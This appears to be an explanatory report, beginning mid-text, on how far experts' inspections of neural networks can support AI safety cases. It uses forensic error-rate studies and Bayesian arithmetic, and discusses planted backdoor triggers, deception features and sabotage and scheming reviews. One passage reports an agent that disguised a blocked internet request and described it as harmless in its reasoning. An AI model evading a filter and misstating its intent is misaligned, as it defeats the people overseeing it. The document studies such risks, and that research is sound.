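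Nearly half of the answers about the three difficult bullets were "inconclusive". The company accepted these as correct because they were the most common answer. If it had left them out, the error rate would have been over a third. Scurich and Albright recommend asking for confidence ratings instead, so nobody has to decide whether "inconclusive" is right or wrong.

### Scoring a probability

The *Brier score* is a simple way to score such answers. If $p_i$ is the probability a reader gives for a fault in case $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if there is a fault and 0 if there isn't, then

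$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

| Reader's probability of a fault | Truth | Squared error |
|---:|---|---:|
| 0.9 | Fault | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | No fault | 0.36 |

The reader's score for these two cases is the average, 0.185. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Readers can't expect to improve their score by exaggerating. If a reader really thinks the probability is $q$ but reports $p$, the score they should expect is

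$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

which is lowest when $p=q$. The score does depend on how common faults are, however. If 20% of the models have faults, someone who says 20% every time will score 0.16 without looking at anything. The laboratory should therefore compare each reader with that baseline, not with 0.25.

### How many faults are enough

A reader who finds all 20 planted faults in a test might still miss a lot of faults. If the true miss rate is $m$, the chance of finding all of $n$ faults is $(1-m)^n$. The highest miss rate that would still give a perfect result 5% of the time is

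$$m = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the upper limit at 95% confidence.

| Planted faults, all found | The miss rate could still be |
|---:|---:|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One miss among 20 faults raises the limit from 13.9% to 21.6%. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms, so the laboratory also needs many sound models.

The formula assumes that the faults are independent samples of the kind of fault the laboratory cares about. Twenty copies of a model with slightly different trigger phrases are closer to one test than to twenty, because a reader who can find the fault in one copy can probably find it in the rest.

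### What tests of fingerprint examiners found

Fingerprint examiners compare a latent print, the often smudged or partial mark left at a crime scene, with a clean print from a known person. Like people who read networks, they rely on trained judgment rather than a numerical standard. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, knowing which pairs came from the same finger.

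Fingerprint examiners wrongly declared a match in only 6 of 4,083 comparisons of different fingers, or 0.1%. They ruled out a true match much more often, in 7.5% of comparisons of the same finger. Most examiners (85%) made this mistake at least once, although 65% of participants said they weren't aware of ever having done so since their training. Years of experience had no significant relation to accuracy.

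Even a study this large couldn't measure each examiner's rate of false matches. The average examiner saw 33 pairs from different fingers, and someone who made no false matches in 33 attempts could still have a true rate of almost 9%. A group average doesn't show individual rates either. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), a newer study of 156 examiners, 0.2% of the responses to pairs from different fingers were false matches, but one person made most of them. The examiners didn't know that 80 of their 100 pairs came from different fingers, as To and Cuellar (2026) note in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*.

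The 2011 study also measured how often examiners make the same mistake. If their errors were independent, two examiners would both wrongly rule out a true match about 0.3% of the time. Ulery and colleagues put the actual rate at 0.85%, because some prints mislead many people. For one pair with a badly distorted print, 15 of 18 examiners ruled out a true match.

*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) retested 72 examiners on 25 fingerprint pairs each had judged about seven months earlier. The examiners did not know they had seen the pairs before. They repeated about 90% of their definite decisions. They corrected 70% of their errors in ruling out true matches, and the researchers estimate that a second examiner working independently would have caught 81% of those errors. A laboratory that can add only one reading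 should therefore probably give it to a different examiner, although repeating a few cases is an easy way to check whether readers are consistent.

### What readers know, and when

Forensic researchers have also tested how expectations affect experts' judgments, which the studies of network explanations have not done. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, had five fingerprint experts re-examine prints that they had judged a definite match about five years earlier. A colleague told each expert that these were the prints the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid bombing. Although the experts were told to ignore this background, three now said that the prints didn't match, one said there wasn't enough information, and only one stood by the original decision.

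Ordinary inconsistency is an unlikely explanation. In the seven-month retest, examiners changed about 11% of their decisions that two prints matched. At that rate, the chance that four or more of five experts would change their minds is less than 1 in 1,000.

The false story about Madrid was unusually strong, though. Dror and Charlton (2006), in *Why Experts Make Errors*, used milder information, such as a confession, and found six changed decisions in 48 trials (12.5%). This rate was hardly higher than in the retest without such information, although changes were most common in difficult cases and when experts had extra information. Other forensic fields show similar effects. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found confirmation bias influenced results in 29 studies across 14 disciplines.

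Dror (2025) argues in *Biased and Biasing* that experts can't remove this kind of bias just by knowing about it or trying hard, and recommends controlling the order in which they see information. For example, a fingerprint examiner should study and document the print from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes a more general version of this rule, in which experts see only relevant information and start with whatever is most objective and least likely to bias them.

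Someone reading a feature dashboard could start with random snippets from the feature's whole range of activation, write a label, and predict whether the feature will be active on each of ten new texts. They would see the top examples only after that, followed by the automatic label and any colleague's opinion. They could revise their label at each stage, but their earlier answers would stay on record. Recording predictions this way makes it harder to dismiss examples that don't fit as noise, or to stop checking as soon as a label seems to fit.

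A second reader shouldn't know the first reader's answer. Scurich and Albright cite the only study of this in firearms work. The odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner didn't know the first one's conclusion. The study used real cases whose true answers were unknown, so it shows that knowing the first answer influenced examiners, but it can't show whether blind checking made them more accurate.

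Readers may also do worse at work than in a test. People are more likely to miss things that are rare, as Dror points out, so a test in which half the models have triggers could overstate how well someone will do in audits where almost no models have them. People may also behave differently when they know they are being tested, and *Blind testing in firearms* gives this as a reason that such tests may inflate accuracy. To deal with this, the Houston Forensic Science Center added test cases that mimic real ones to its examiners' normal work, as Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) describe in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*. An AI laboratory could do this more easily because it would not have to fabricate physical evidence.

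### Getting more from each rating

Crowd workers can help check readers' labels, but their ratings are noisy, and collecting many of them is expensive. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues tried to solve both problems for image networks in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025). If a neuron is labeled as a lizard detector, workers mark which images contain a lizard. The label's score is the correlation between the presence of a lizard and the neuron's activation across the whole dataset, so a label scores badly if it fits only the images that activate the neuron most.

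Having three workers mark every image would cost about $600 per label. A small random sample is much cheaper but might not contain a single lizard. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore use SigLIP, a model that judges how well an image matches a piece of text, to guess which images contain one. Write $a_i$ for the neuron's activation on image $i$ and $s_i$ for SigLIP's guess, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. The chance of selecting the image is roughly

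$$q_i \propto |a_i s_i|$$

Workers therefore mostly see the images that affect the correlation most. Counting every image equally would distort the result, so each image's weight is its chance of selection in a plain random sample divided by $q_i$. An image 50 times as likely to be selected as it would be in a plain random sample counts one-fiftieth as much.

The second step combines the workers' answers. Workers were wrong about 13% of the time on images with known answers, which is a serious problem for rare concepts. Suppose that one image in 100 contains a lizard, and that two of three workers say they see one in a particular image. A majority vote would accept the lizard. But by Bayes' rule, the odds that it is there are

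$$\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times\frac{0.87}{0.13}\times\frac{0.87}{0.13}\times\frac{0.13}{0.87}\approx 0.07$$

or a probability of about 6%. If all three workers say yes, it rises to 75%. In the version that worked best, SigLIP's guess for the image replaces the 1% starting probability.

*Beyond Top Activations* (2026), the published version of this work, reports that the first step cut the number of images needed by a factor of about 13, and the second cut the number of ratings per image by a factor of about three. Together they made the evaluation about 40 times cheaper.

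The 2025 version used these methods to compare five ways of labelling neurons, on 100 neurons from each of two networks. The best method was the only one designed to describe the whole range of activations. Its labels had an average correlation of only 0.19 with activation, and labels from the others averaged 0.12 to 0.16. A correlation of 0.19 means a label accounts for about 4% of the variation in a neuron's activation, although workers' errors probably lowered the figure.

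SigLIP's guesses may have biased the results toward that method, because it also used SigLIP to choose its labels. The method still came first when the researchers combined the ratings without those guesses, but by smaller margins. The Bayesian step also assumes that workers make independent mistakes. If one worker misidentifies a newt, the next probably will too, so three identical answers are weaker evidence than the formula implies.

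The workers in this study only said what was in the pictures and didn't interpret the network. That makes the method useful for testing readers, because a laboratory could score a specialist's label the same way as a machine's.

### Warnings and feedback

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested whether telling people about a model's limits improves their judgment of it. The experiment was preregistered, meaning that they recorded their hypotheses in advance. They showed 418 people in the UK an AI system that looks for skin cancer. Each person saw 15 cases, with a cancer score, a reliability score and a saliency map, and rated how much they trusted each prediction and how accurate they thought it was.

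Five groups received different introductions. One group saw no example predictions. Another saw one confident and one unconfident prediction. A third saw the same kinds of examples and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction.

The warning had little effect. It made no reliable difference to trust in the system as a whole. For individual cases, the warned group's calibration differed from the no-example group's in only some analyses, and Ventura and colleagues call these differences inconsistent. The fairest comparison is with the group that saw both examples without the warning, and the warned group didn't differ significantly from that group.

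Calibration didn't improve over the 15 cases either, which is unsurprising because only the researchers knew which predictions were right. The set of cases people saw explained much more of the variation in calibration than the introduction did, and Ventura and colleagues suggest that people noticed differences in the predictions' quality. But the researchers measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and the system's performance on those cases, so someone who rated every prediction 70% would also seem better calibrated on some sets than on others.

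Feedback looks more promising. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge from an AI's stated confidence whether its answer was right, and told them after each of 50 trials whether it was. When the AI was overconfident, people's accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. In the hardest version, where high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of people never learned the pattern well.

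Learning to interpret one number is much easier than learning to read a circuit diagram, so this is only indirect evidence about interpretability. A laboratory could find out whether feedback helps its readers by showing them the right answers after a test and then testing them on new cases. The new cases should include kinds of fault that weren't in the first test, since readers might otherwise learn only to recognise the organisers' way of planting faults.

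### From planted faults to real ones

Fingerprint researchers can produce as many cases with known answers as they need. The 356 latent prints in the 2011 study came from just 21 people. Interpretability researchers have to train a model to plant a fault in it, and nobody has a complete list of the natural faults in any large language model. Fingerprints stay much the same from year to year, while a laboratory's next model may have quite different internals, so a reader's score can go out of date.

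Interpretability researchers have plenty of right answers to questions about whether a feature will be active on a particular text. A reader could make hundreds of such predictions in a day. But someone who predicts activations well might still fail to notice that a model is deceiving its users, and right answers to that kind of question are scarce.

Scores on planted faults or toy networks may therefore not carry over to real models. The firearms tests show how serious this can be, since the false match rate went from about 1% to nearly 20% within a single company's tests. Scurich and Albright argue that a test can't reveal the error rate in real cases unless its items are about as difficult as real cases. Nobody can currently show that planted faults are about as difficult to judge as real ones.

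A bad score is still informative. Scurich and Albright compare this kind of test to checking a measuring instrument, which can show that the instrument is unreliable but can't guarantee that it will be accurate in the field. A reader who misses half of the planted triggers might do better with natural faults, but the laboratory would have no good reason to count on it.

The laboratory can also test how well readers' scores on one kind of fault predict their scores on another. It could plant the same fault by several training methods, make some versions much subtler than others, and report a separate score for each version. If readers do well on the crude versions and badly on the subtle ones, their average score is a poor guide to how well they would detect natural faults, which may be subtler still. If they score about as well on kinds of fault they have never practised on, there is more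 reason to trust them with a new model.

Some older models had natural faults that people discovered only after release. A laboratory could run a more direct check by giving these models to readers who haven't heard about the faults. There would be few such cases, and they would leave out any fault that nobody has found yet.

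## How much weight a safety case can give to expert inspection

A reader's test scores matter most when someone must decide whether a model is safe enough to use. Some AI developers and government institutes are interested in justifying that decision with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers already write safety cases for aircraft, railways and nuclear power stations.

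### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a safety case. A *claim* is a statement that is true or false, such as "this model has no hidden trigger". *Evidence*, such as a test result, establishes facts that people can trust. An *argument* is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim. If the evidence is a reader's report of finding no trigger, the argument has to explain why the reader would probably have found one if it existed.

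A safety case for an aircraft usually starts from the design. Engineers specify what each component must do, check that it does it, and use those results to argue that the whole aircraft is safe. They can't do this for a language model, because developers discover many of its abilities only after training.

Lee and colleagues list seven families of evidence for AI systems, including expert judgement and mechanistic evidence, which is about a model's internal workings. An expert's reading of a network belongs to both, so it depends on the tool as well as the reader. Lee and colleagues also want quality criteria that make the evidence robust, traceable and sufficient. For a reading, this could mean that a second reader with a second autoencoder reaches the same conclusion, that anyone can trace a label back to the examples behind it, and that the reader examined enough of the network.

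Including expert inspection in the template doesn't make today's inspections strong evidence. Lee and colleagues themselves write that the internal mechanisms of large networks are "not interpretable in causal or mechanistic terms", and that arguments that rely on understanding each component can't fully apply.

Readers can contribute to a safety case by reporting a fault, or by reporting that they looked and found none. A reported fault is easier to support because other people can check it. If a reader suspects that a certain phrase makes the model misbehave, someone can test this by typing the phrase. If the model misbehaves, the reader's error rate no longer matters. The developer can then try to fix the fault and show that the phrase no longer causes the misbehavior.

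No single test phrase can confirm an expert's report that a model has no faults, because the report covers every phrase anyone could type, including those the expert never thought of. The report's value depends mostly on how often the expert misses faults, and a laboratory can count misses only for faults it knows about.

### What a clean report is worth

Let $\pi$ be the probability of a fault before the inspection, $d$ the reader's detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a fault after a clean report is

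$$\frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d)+(1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

Suppose that $\pi$ is 10%, $d$ is 75% and $f$ is 10%. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have a fault, and the reader passes 25 of them. The reader also passes 810 of the 900 sound ones. So 25 of the 835 clean reports are wrong, and a clean report lowers the probability of a fault from 10% to about 3%.

The result is very sensitive to the detection rate. The table keeps the other two numbers the same.

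| Detection rate | Probability of a fault after a clean report |
|---:|---:|
| 10% | 10.0% |
| 19% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 5.8% |
| 75% | 3.0% |
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

In the first row, the reader passes faulty and sound models equally often, so a clean report provides no information. The 19% and 99% are the ends of the confidence interval for the human teams' detection rate in the best-known auditing game. If that game were the only evidence about a reader's detection rate, the 3% could be anything from 0.1% to 9.1%.

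For a model that could do great harm, a 3% chance of a fault would be far too high. To lower the estimated probability of a fault from 10% to 0.1%, a reader with the same false alarm rate would need to detect about 99.2% of faults. To demonstrate that detection rate with 95% confidence, the reader would have to be tested on about 370 independent planted faults and find them all.

The probability of a fault before the inspection matters just as much. A clean report from the reader in the example divides the odds of a fault by 3.6, whatever they were before. A 50% probability would fall to 22%, and a 1% probability to 0.3%. If a developer ends up at 0.3%, most of that confidence comes from whatever justified the 1%.

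### A second reader

When a second reader with the same error rates also finds nothing, the probability of a fault falls from 3% to about 0.9% if the two readers make independent mistakes, but stays at 3% if they make exactly the same ones. Between these extremes, the probability depends on how strongly the two readers' reports are correlated among faulty models and among sound ones. The table uses the same value for both correlations.

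| Correlation between the readers | Probability of a fault after two clean reports |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% |
| 0.8 | 2.6% |
| 1 | 3.0% |

The results from Jin and colleagues suggested a correlation of roughly 0.8 between the errors that people and GPT-5 mini made when they predicted feature activations from the same material. Finding faults is a different task, and the correlation could be much lower. But if it were that high, the second reader would add very little.

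When two experts inspect a model and both report no faults, a safety case shouldn't count their reports as two separate pieces of evidence until somebody has measured how often both experts miss the same planted faults. The developer might gain more by giving the second expert a different tool, or a different part of the model to inspect.

### The part nobody examined

These calculations assume that the reader examined the whole model. If the reader examined only 30% of its computation, the result also depends on where the fault could be. The simplest assumption is that the fault is in one place and is equally likely to be anywhere in the computation.

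If the fault is in the examined part, the reader misses it 25% of the time. If it is elsewhere, the examined part is sound, so the reader gives a clean report 90% of the time. The chance of a clean report on a faulty model is then

$$0.3\times0.25+0.7\times0.9=0.705$$

and the probability of a fault after a clean report is 8.0%, instead of 3.0%. A second independent reader of the same part would lower it only to 7.4%. Even a perfect inspection of that part would leave 7.2%, because most faults would be somewhere else.

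A fault may not be equally likely to be anywhere, and other assumptions give quite different answers.

| Chance that a fault would be in the examined part | After one clean report | After two independent clean reports |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 9.3% | 9.2% |
| 30% | 8.0% | 7.4% |
| 80% | 4.5% | 2.8% |
| 100% | 3.0% | 0.9% |

The 80% might be reasonable if researchers know where faults of this kind usually form and examine that part first. The 10% might be reasonable after several rounds of inspection, because if a developer fixes every fault readers find, the remaining faults will tend to be where readers don't look.

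The percentages that researchers report can't go directly into this table, because they don't measure the chance that a fault lies in the part people can see. The largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations it was trained on, and one public diagram of the Dallas prompt covered 30% of the influence on a single answer. A trigger that appears in one prompt in a million would contribute almost nothing to the variance, so an autoencoder could leave it out and still score well.

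Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that researchers can find evidence for or against a particular hypothesis, but that to show a model has no mechanism for deception, they would have to know they hadn't just missed it. It is unclear whether understanding 90% or 99.99% of the model would be enough. Nanda sees interpretability as one useful signal among several imperfect safeguards. Google DeepMind said the same year that interpretability was still far from providing the confidence needed for a safety case built on it.

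One way to avoid the problem would be to run only the part of the model that people understand. Nothing would be left unexamined, but that part would have to be good enough to use on its own. The stand-in models that Ameisen and colleagues built were far from good enough.

### What Anthropic has used readings for

Anthropic first used mechanistic interpretability tools in a system card (the technical report that accompanies a new model) in 2025, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In February 2026, it "experimented with" Activation Oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features as practical tools for investigating the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.6.

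That is a modest role, but readings also supported a larger claim about the same model. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models and their risks, reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. One of the report's main claims was that an alignment assessment had found no evidence of dangerous misaligned goals. The assessment drew on simulated scenarios, interpretability investigations, monitoring of the model in use and external testing. The claim rests on all of these together, with no stated likelihood that any of them would have found such goals if they existed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) likewise lists exploratory interpretability investigations as one of several sources of support.

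The argument in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* has much the same form as the calculation above. Claim 1, that a model trained in Anthropic's usual way is relatively unlikely to have dangerous goals, supplies the starting probability. Claim 2 corresponds to the clean report. Claim 3 is that the model was unable to undermine the assessment, partly because it is unreliable on complex tasks. If Claim 3 is true, the model did not succeed in hiding a fault, but readers can still overlook one that was not hidden.

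Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, has a section on the model's internals. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the card, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a single snapshot of the model, at one layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. The autoencoder's features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". *Section 4b* of the same summary describes an automated pipeline that made the first reading, identifying features for concepts such as deception and distress and using them to flag transcripts from the model's training.

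Flagging transcripts is a good use of features, because a person can read a flagged transcript to see what happened. Unflagged transcripts are more of a problem, because a deception feature as insensitive as some that Tian and colleagues found would miss many deceptive ones. Someone could estimate how many by reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts, at least for deception that is visible in the text.

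Anthropic also looked in the activations for signs that the model knew it was being tested but hadn't said so. Yalvaçer explains in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that the researchers then suppressed those activations to see whether the model behaved differently. This test provides stronger evidence than interpreting the activations alone. If the model behaves worse, its good behaviour in earlier tests becomes suspect. If nothing changes, either the awareness made no difference or the researchers suppressed the wrong activations.

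In a later case, a reading of an agent's activations supported a finding that it had misbehaved. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), describes an agent based on Claude Mythos 5 that was not allowed to use the internet. After a filter blocked its first attempt, the agent disguised a second one, while describing the request as harmless in its written reasoning. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into plain text, to confirm that the agent was deliberately looking for a way round the restriction.

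The disguised request was already strong evidence, and anyone could check it in the logs. The decoded text mainly adds a claim about intent. IT之家 gives no error rate for that claim, and such descriptions are sometimes false. The interpretation would be more convincing if it came from someone who didn't know about the request.

Incidents have changed Anthropic's overall judgement of risk more than readings have. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from very low to low because of disclosures about incidents.

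Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that unknown severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". This conclusion depends heavily on whether the pieces of evidence behind it are independent, because each supports only a weaker claim. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each suggest that such misalignment is "unlikely". Experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, and a review of how the models were trained, each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely".

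Four weak reasons can add up to a strong one only if they don't share a weakness. Experience with earlier models and the assessment of the new ones are both reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed severe misalignment. If models are good at hiding misbehaviour, both reasons become weaker. Anthropic acknowledges that models might be better at hiding misbehaviour, and might recognise tests more often, than it believes.

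### What outsiders can check

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's examination of the August argument. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR kept all its conclusions. METR expects different terms in future.

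Reviewers who have only documents can judge whether the conclusions follow from the evidence, but they can't open a dashboard and reread the features. Simula, a Norwegian research organisation, worked from documents for its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. It compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google to assess how transparent and verifiable they were. To let outsiders test an interpretation of a feature, a developer would have to give them the material the original reader saw, along with some controls, and hide the original label until they had written their own.

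Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, tried a more formal approach. Google DeepMind had argued in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. To do that, a model would need to be both as stealthy as a top human and aware of its own situation, and behavioural tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on this argument for three months.

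Two of them weighed the evidence by asking how much more likely each result was if the claim was true than if it was false. The same comparison turns a detection rate and a false alarm rate into a probability. But Barrett and colleagues decided not to publish numbers because the likelihoods were highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disagreements were about whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results would carry over to real use.

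The two reviewers used verbal grades, rating the tests as moderate confirmation that Gemini lacked top human-level stealth on Google DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak confirmation that it lacked such stealth in real use. The grades for situational awareness followed the same pattern. The reviewers found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but they said its outputs were "not directly useful".

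This is a fair warning about the calculations above, which give exact answers from guessed inputs. Planted faults would make one of these inputs, the detection rate, less of a guess than the likelihoods Barrett and colleagues had to estimate, but they wouldn't remove the doubt about real use. The calculations still help compare options because they show that a second reader of the same 30% of a model adds much less than a first reader of the rest.

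Barrett and colleagues also note that Google DeepMind's tests show how Gemini behaved on certain tasks, while the safety claim is that it lacks certain dangerous abilities. They argue that behavioural tests alone can't give enough assurance when the stakes are this high, which is a reason to want evidence from inside the model. That is a good argument for better inspection, but it doesn't make today's inspection more reliable.

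Even a perfect inspection would support only the specific claim readers were checking. Barrett and colleagues cite the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers with no stealth involved. If a reader correctly reported that a model had no secret aims, that would not be evidence about the chance of a similar accident.

### What a safety case could claim today

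Someone who trusts the signal of structure could use an expert's reading of a model's features to argue that a fault may be present. A tight cluster of features about deceiving auditors, active whenever the model writes to its auditors, would justify delaying a release even if no one could yet fully explain it. But Olah and Jermyn's argument applies to patterns too rich to be an accident, and it doesn't support any conclusion from the absence of a pattern. An expert's failure to find anything suspicious supports a safety case only if there is reason to think that the fault would have looked suspicious.

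People who treat readings as hypotheses would allow claims that an experiment has tested, such as that disabling a certain circuit stops a certain behaviour on stated prompts. They could also report having looked for five specific faults with tests that would have revealed them. These claims are narrow, and the tests need checking too. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, studied language models that flag unusual days in simulated workplace logs. Five features were more active on days when workers misused their access, which might suggest that they detect misuse. Removing them made the model worse at predicting what workers did on those days. But compared with removing other features, the effect was no greater than on normal days, so the test didn't support the interpretation that these features detect misuse.

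Angdembay also compared removing features with a control edit that left them in place but was otherwise as similar as possible. The result depended on how the experimenter measured similarity. In 33 of 34 runs, shifting the similarity measure in the least favourable direction, by at most 18% of the distance between two standard measures, removed at least 58% of the difference between the two edits or reversed it. Random shifts of the same size left most of the difference intact. Researchers should therefore choose the control before they see the result, and a safety case that relies on such an experiment should state how they chose it.

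An assessor can get the numbers for the formula only by treating readers as instruments. A developer could accurately claim that readers who found 75% of planted triggers, with false alarms on 10% of sound models, found none in this model. But that claim would apply only to triggers like the planted ones. A cautious assessor might assume a detection rate of 19%, the lower end of the auditing game's interval, and only a 30% chance that the examined part contained the fault, if there was one. A clean report would then lower the probability of a fault from 10% to 9.7%.

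Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly, and they treat the study of mechanisms as one method among many. A developer can test how much a safety case depends on inspections that found no fault by removing them from the case. If the remaining evidence still justifies the release, inspection was a useful extra chance to catch a fault. Otherwise, the release depends on how often inspectors detect naturally occurring faults, which nobody yet knows how to measure.
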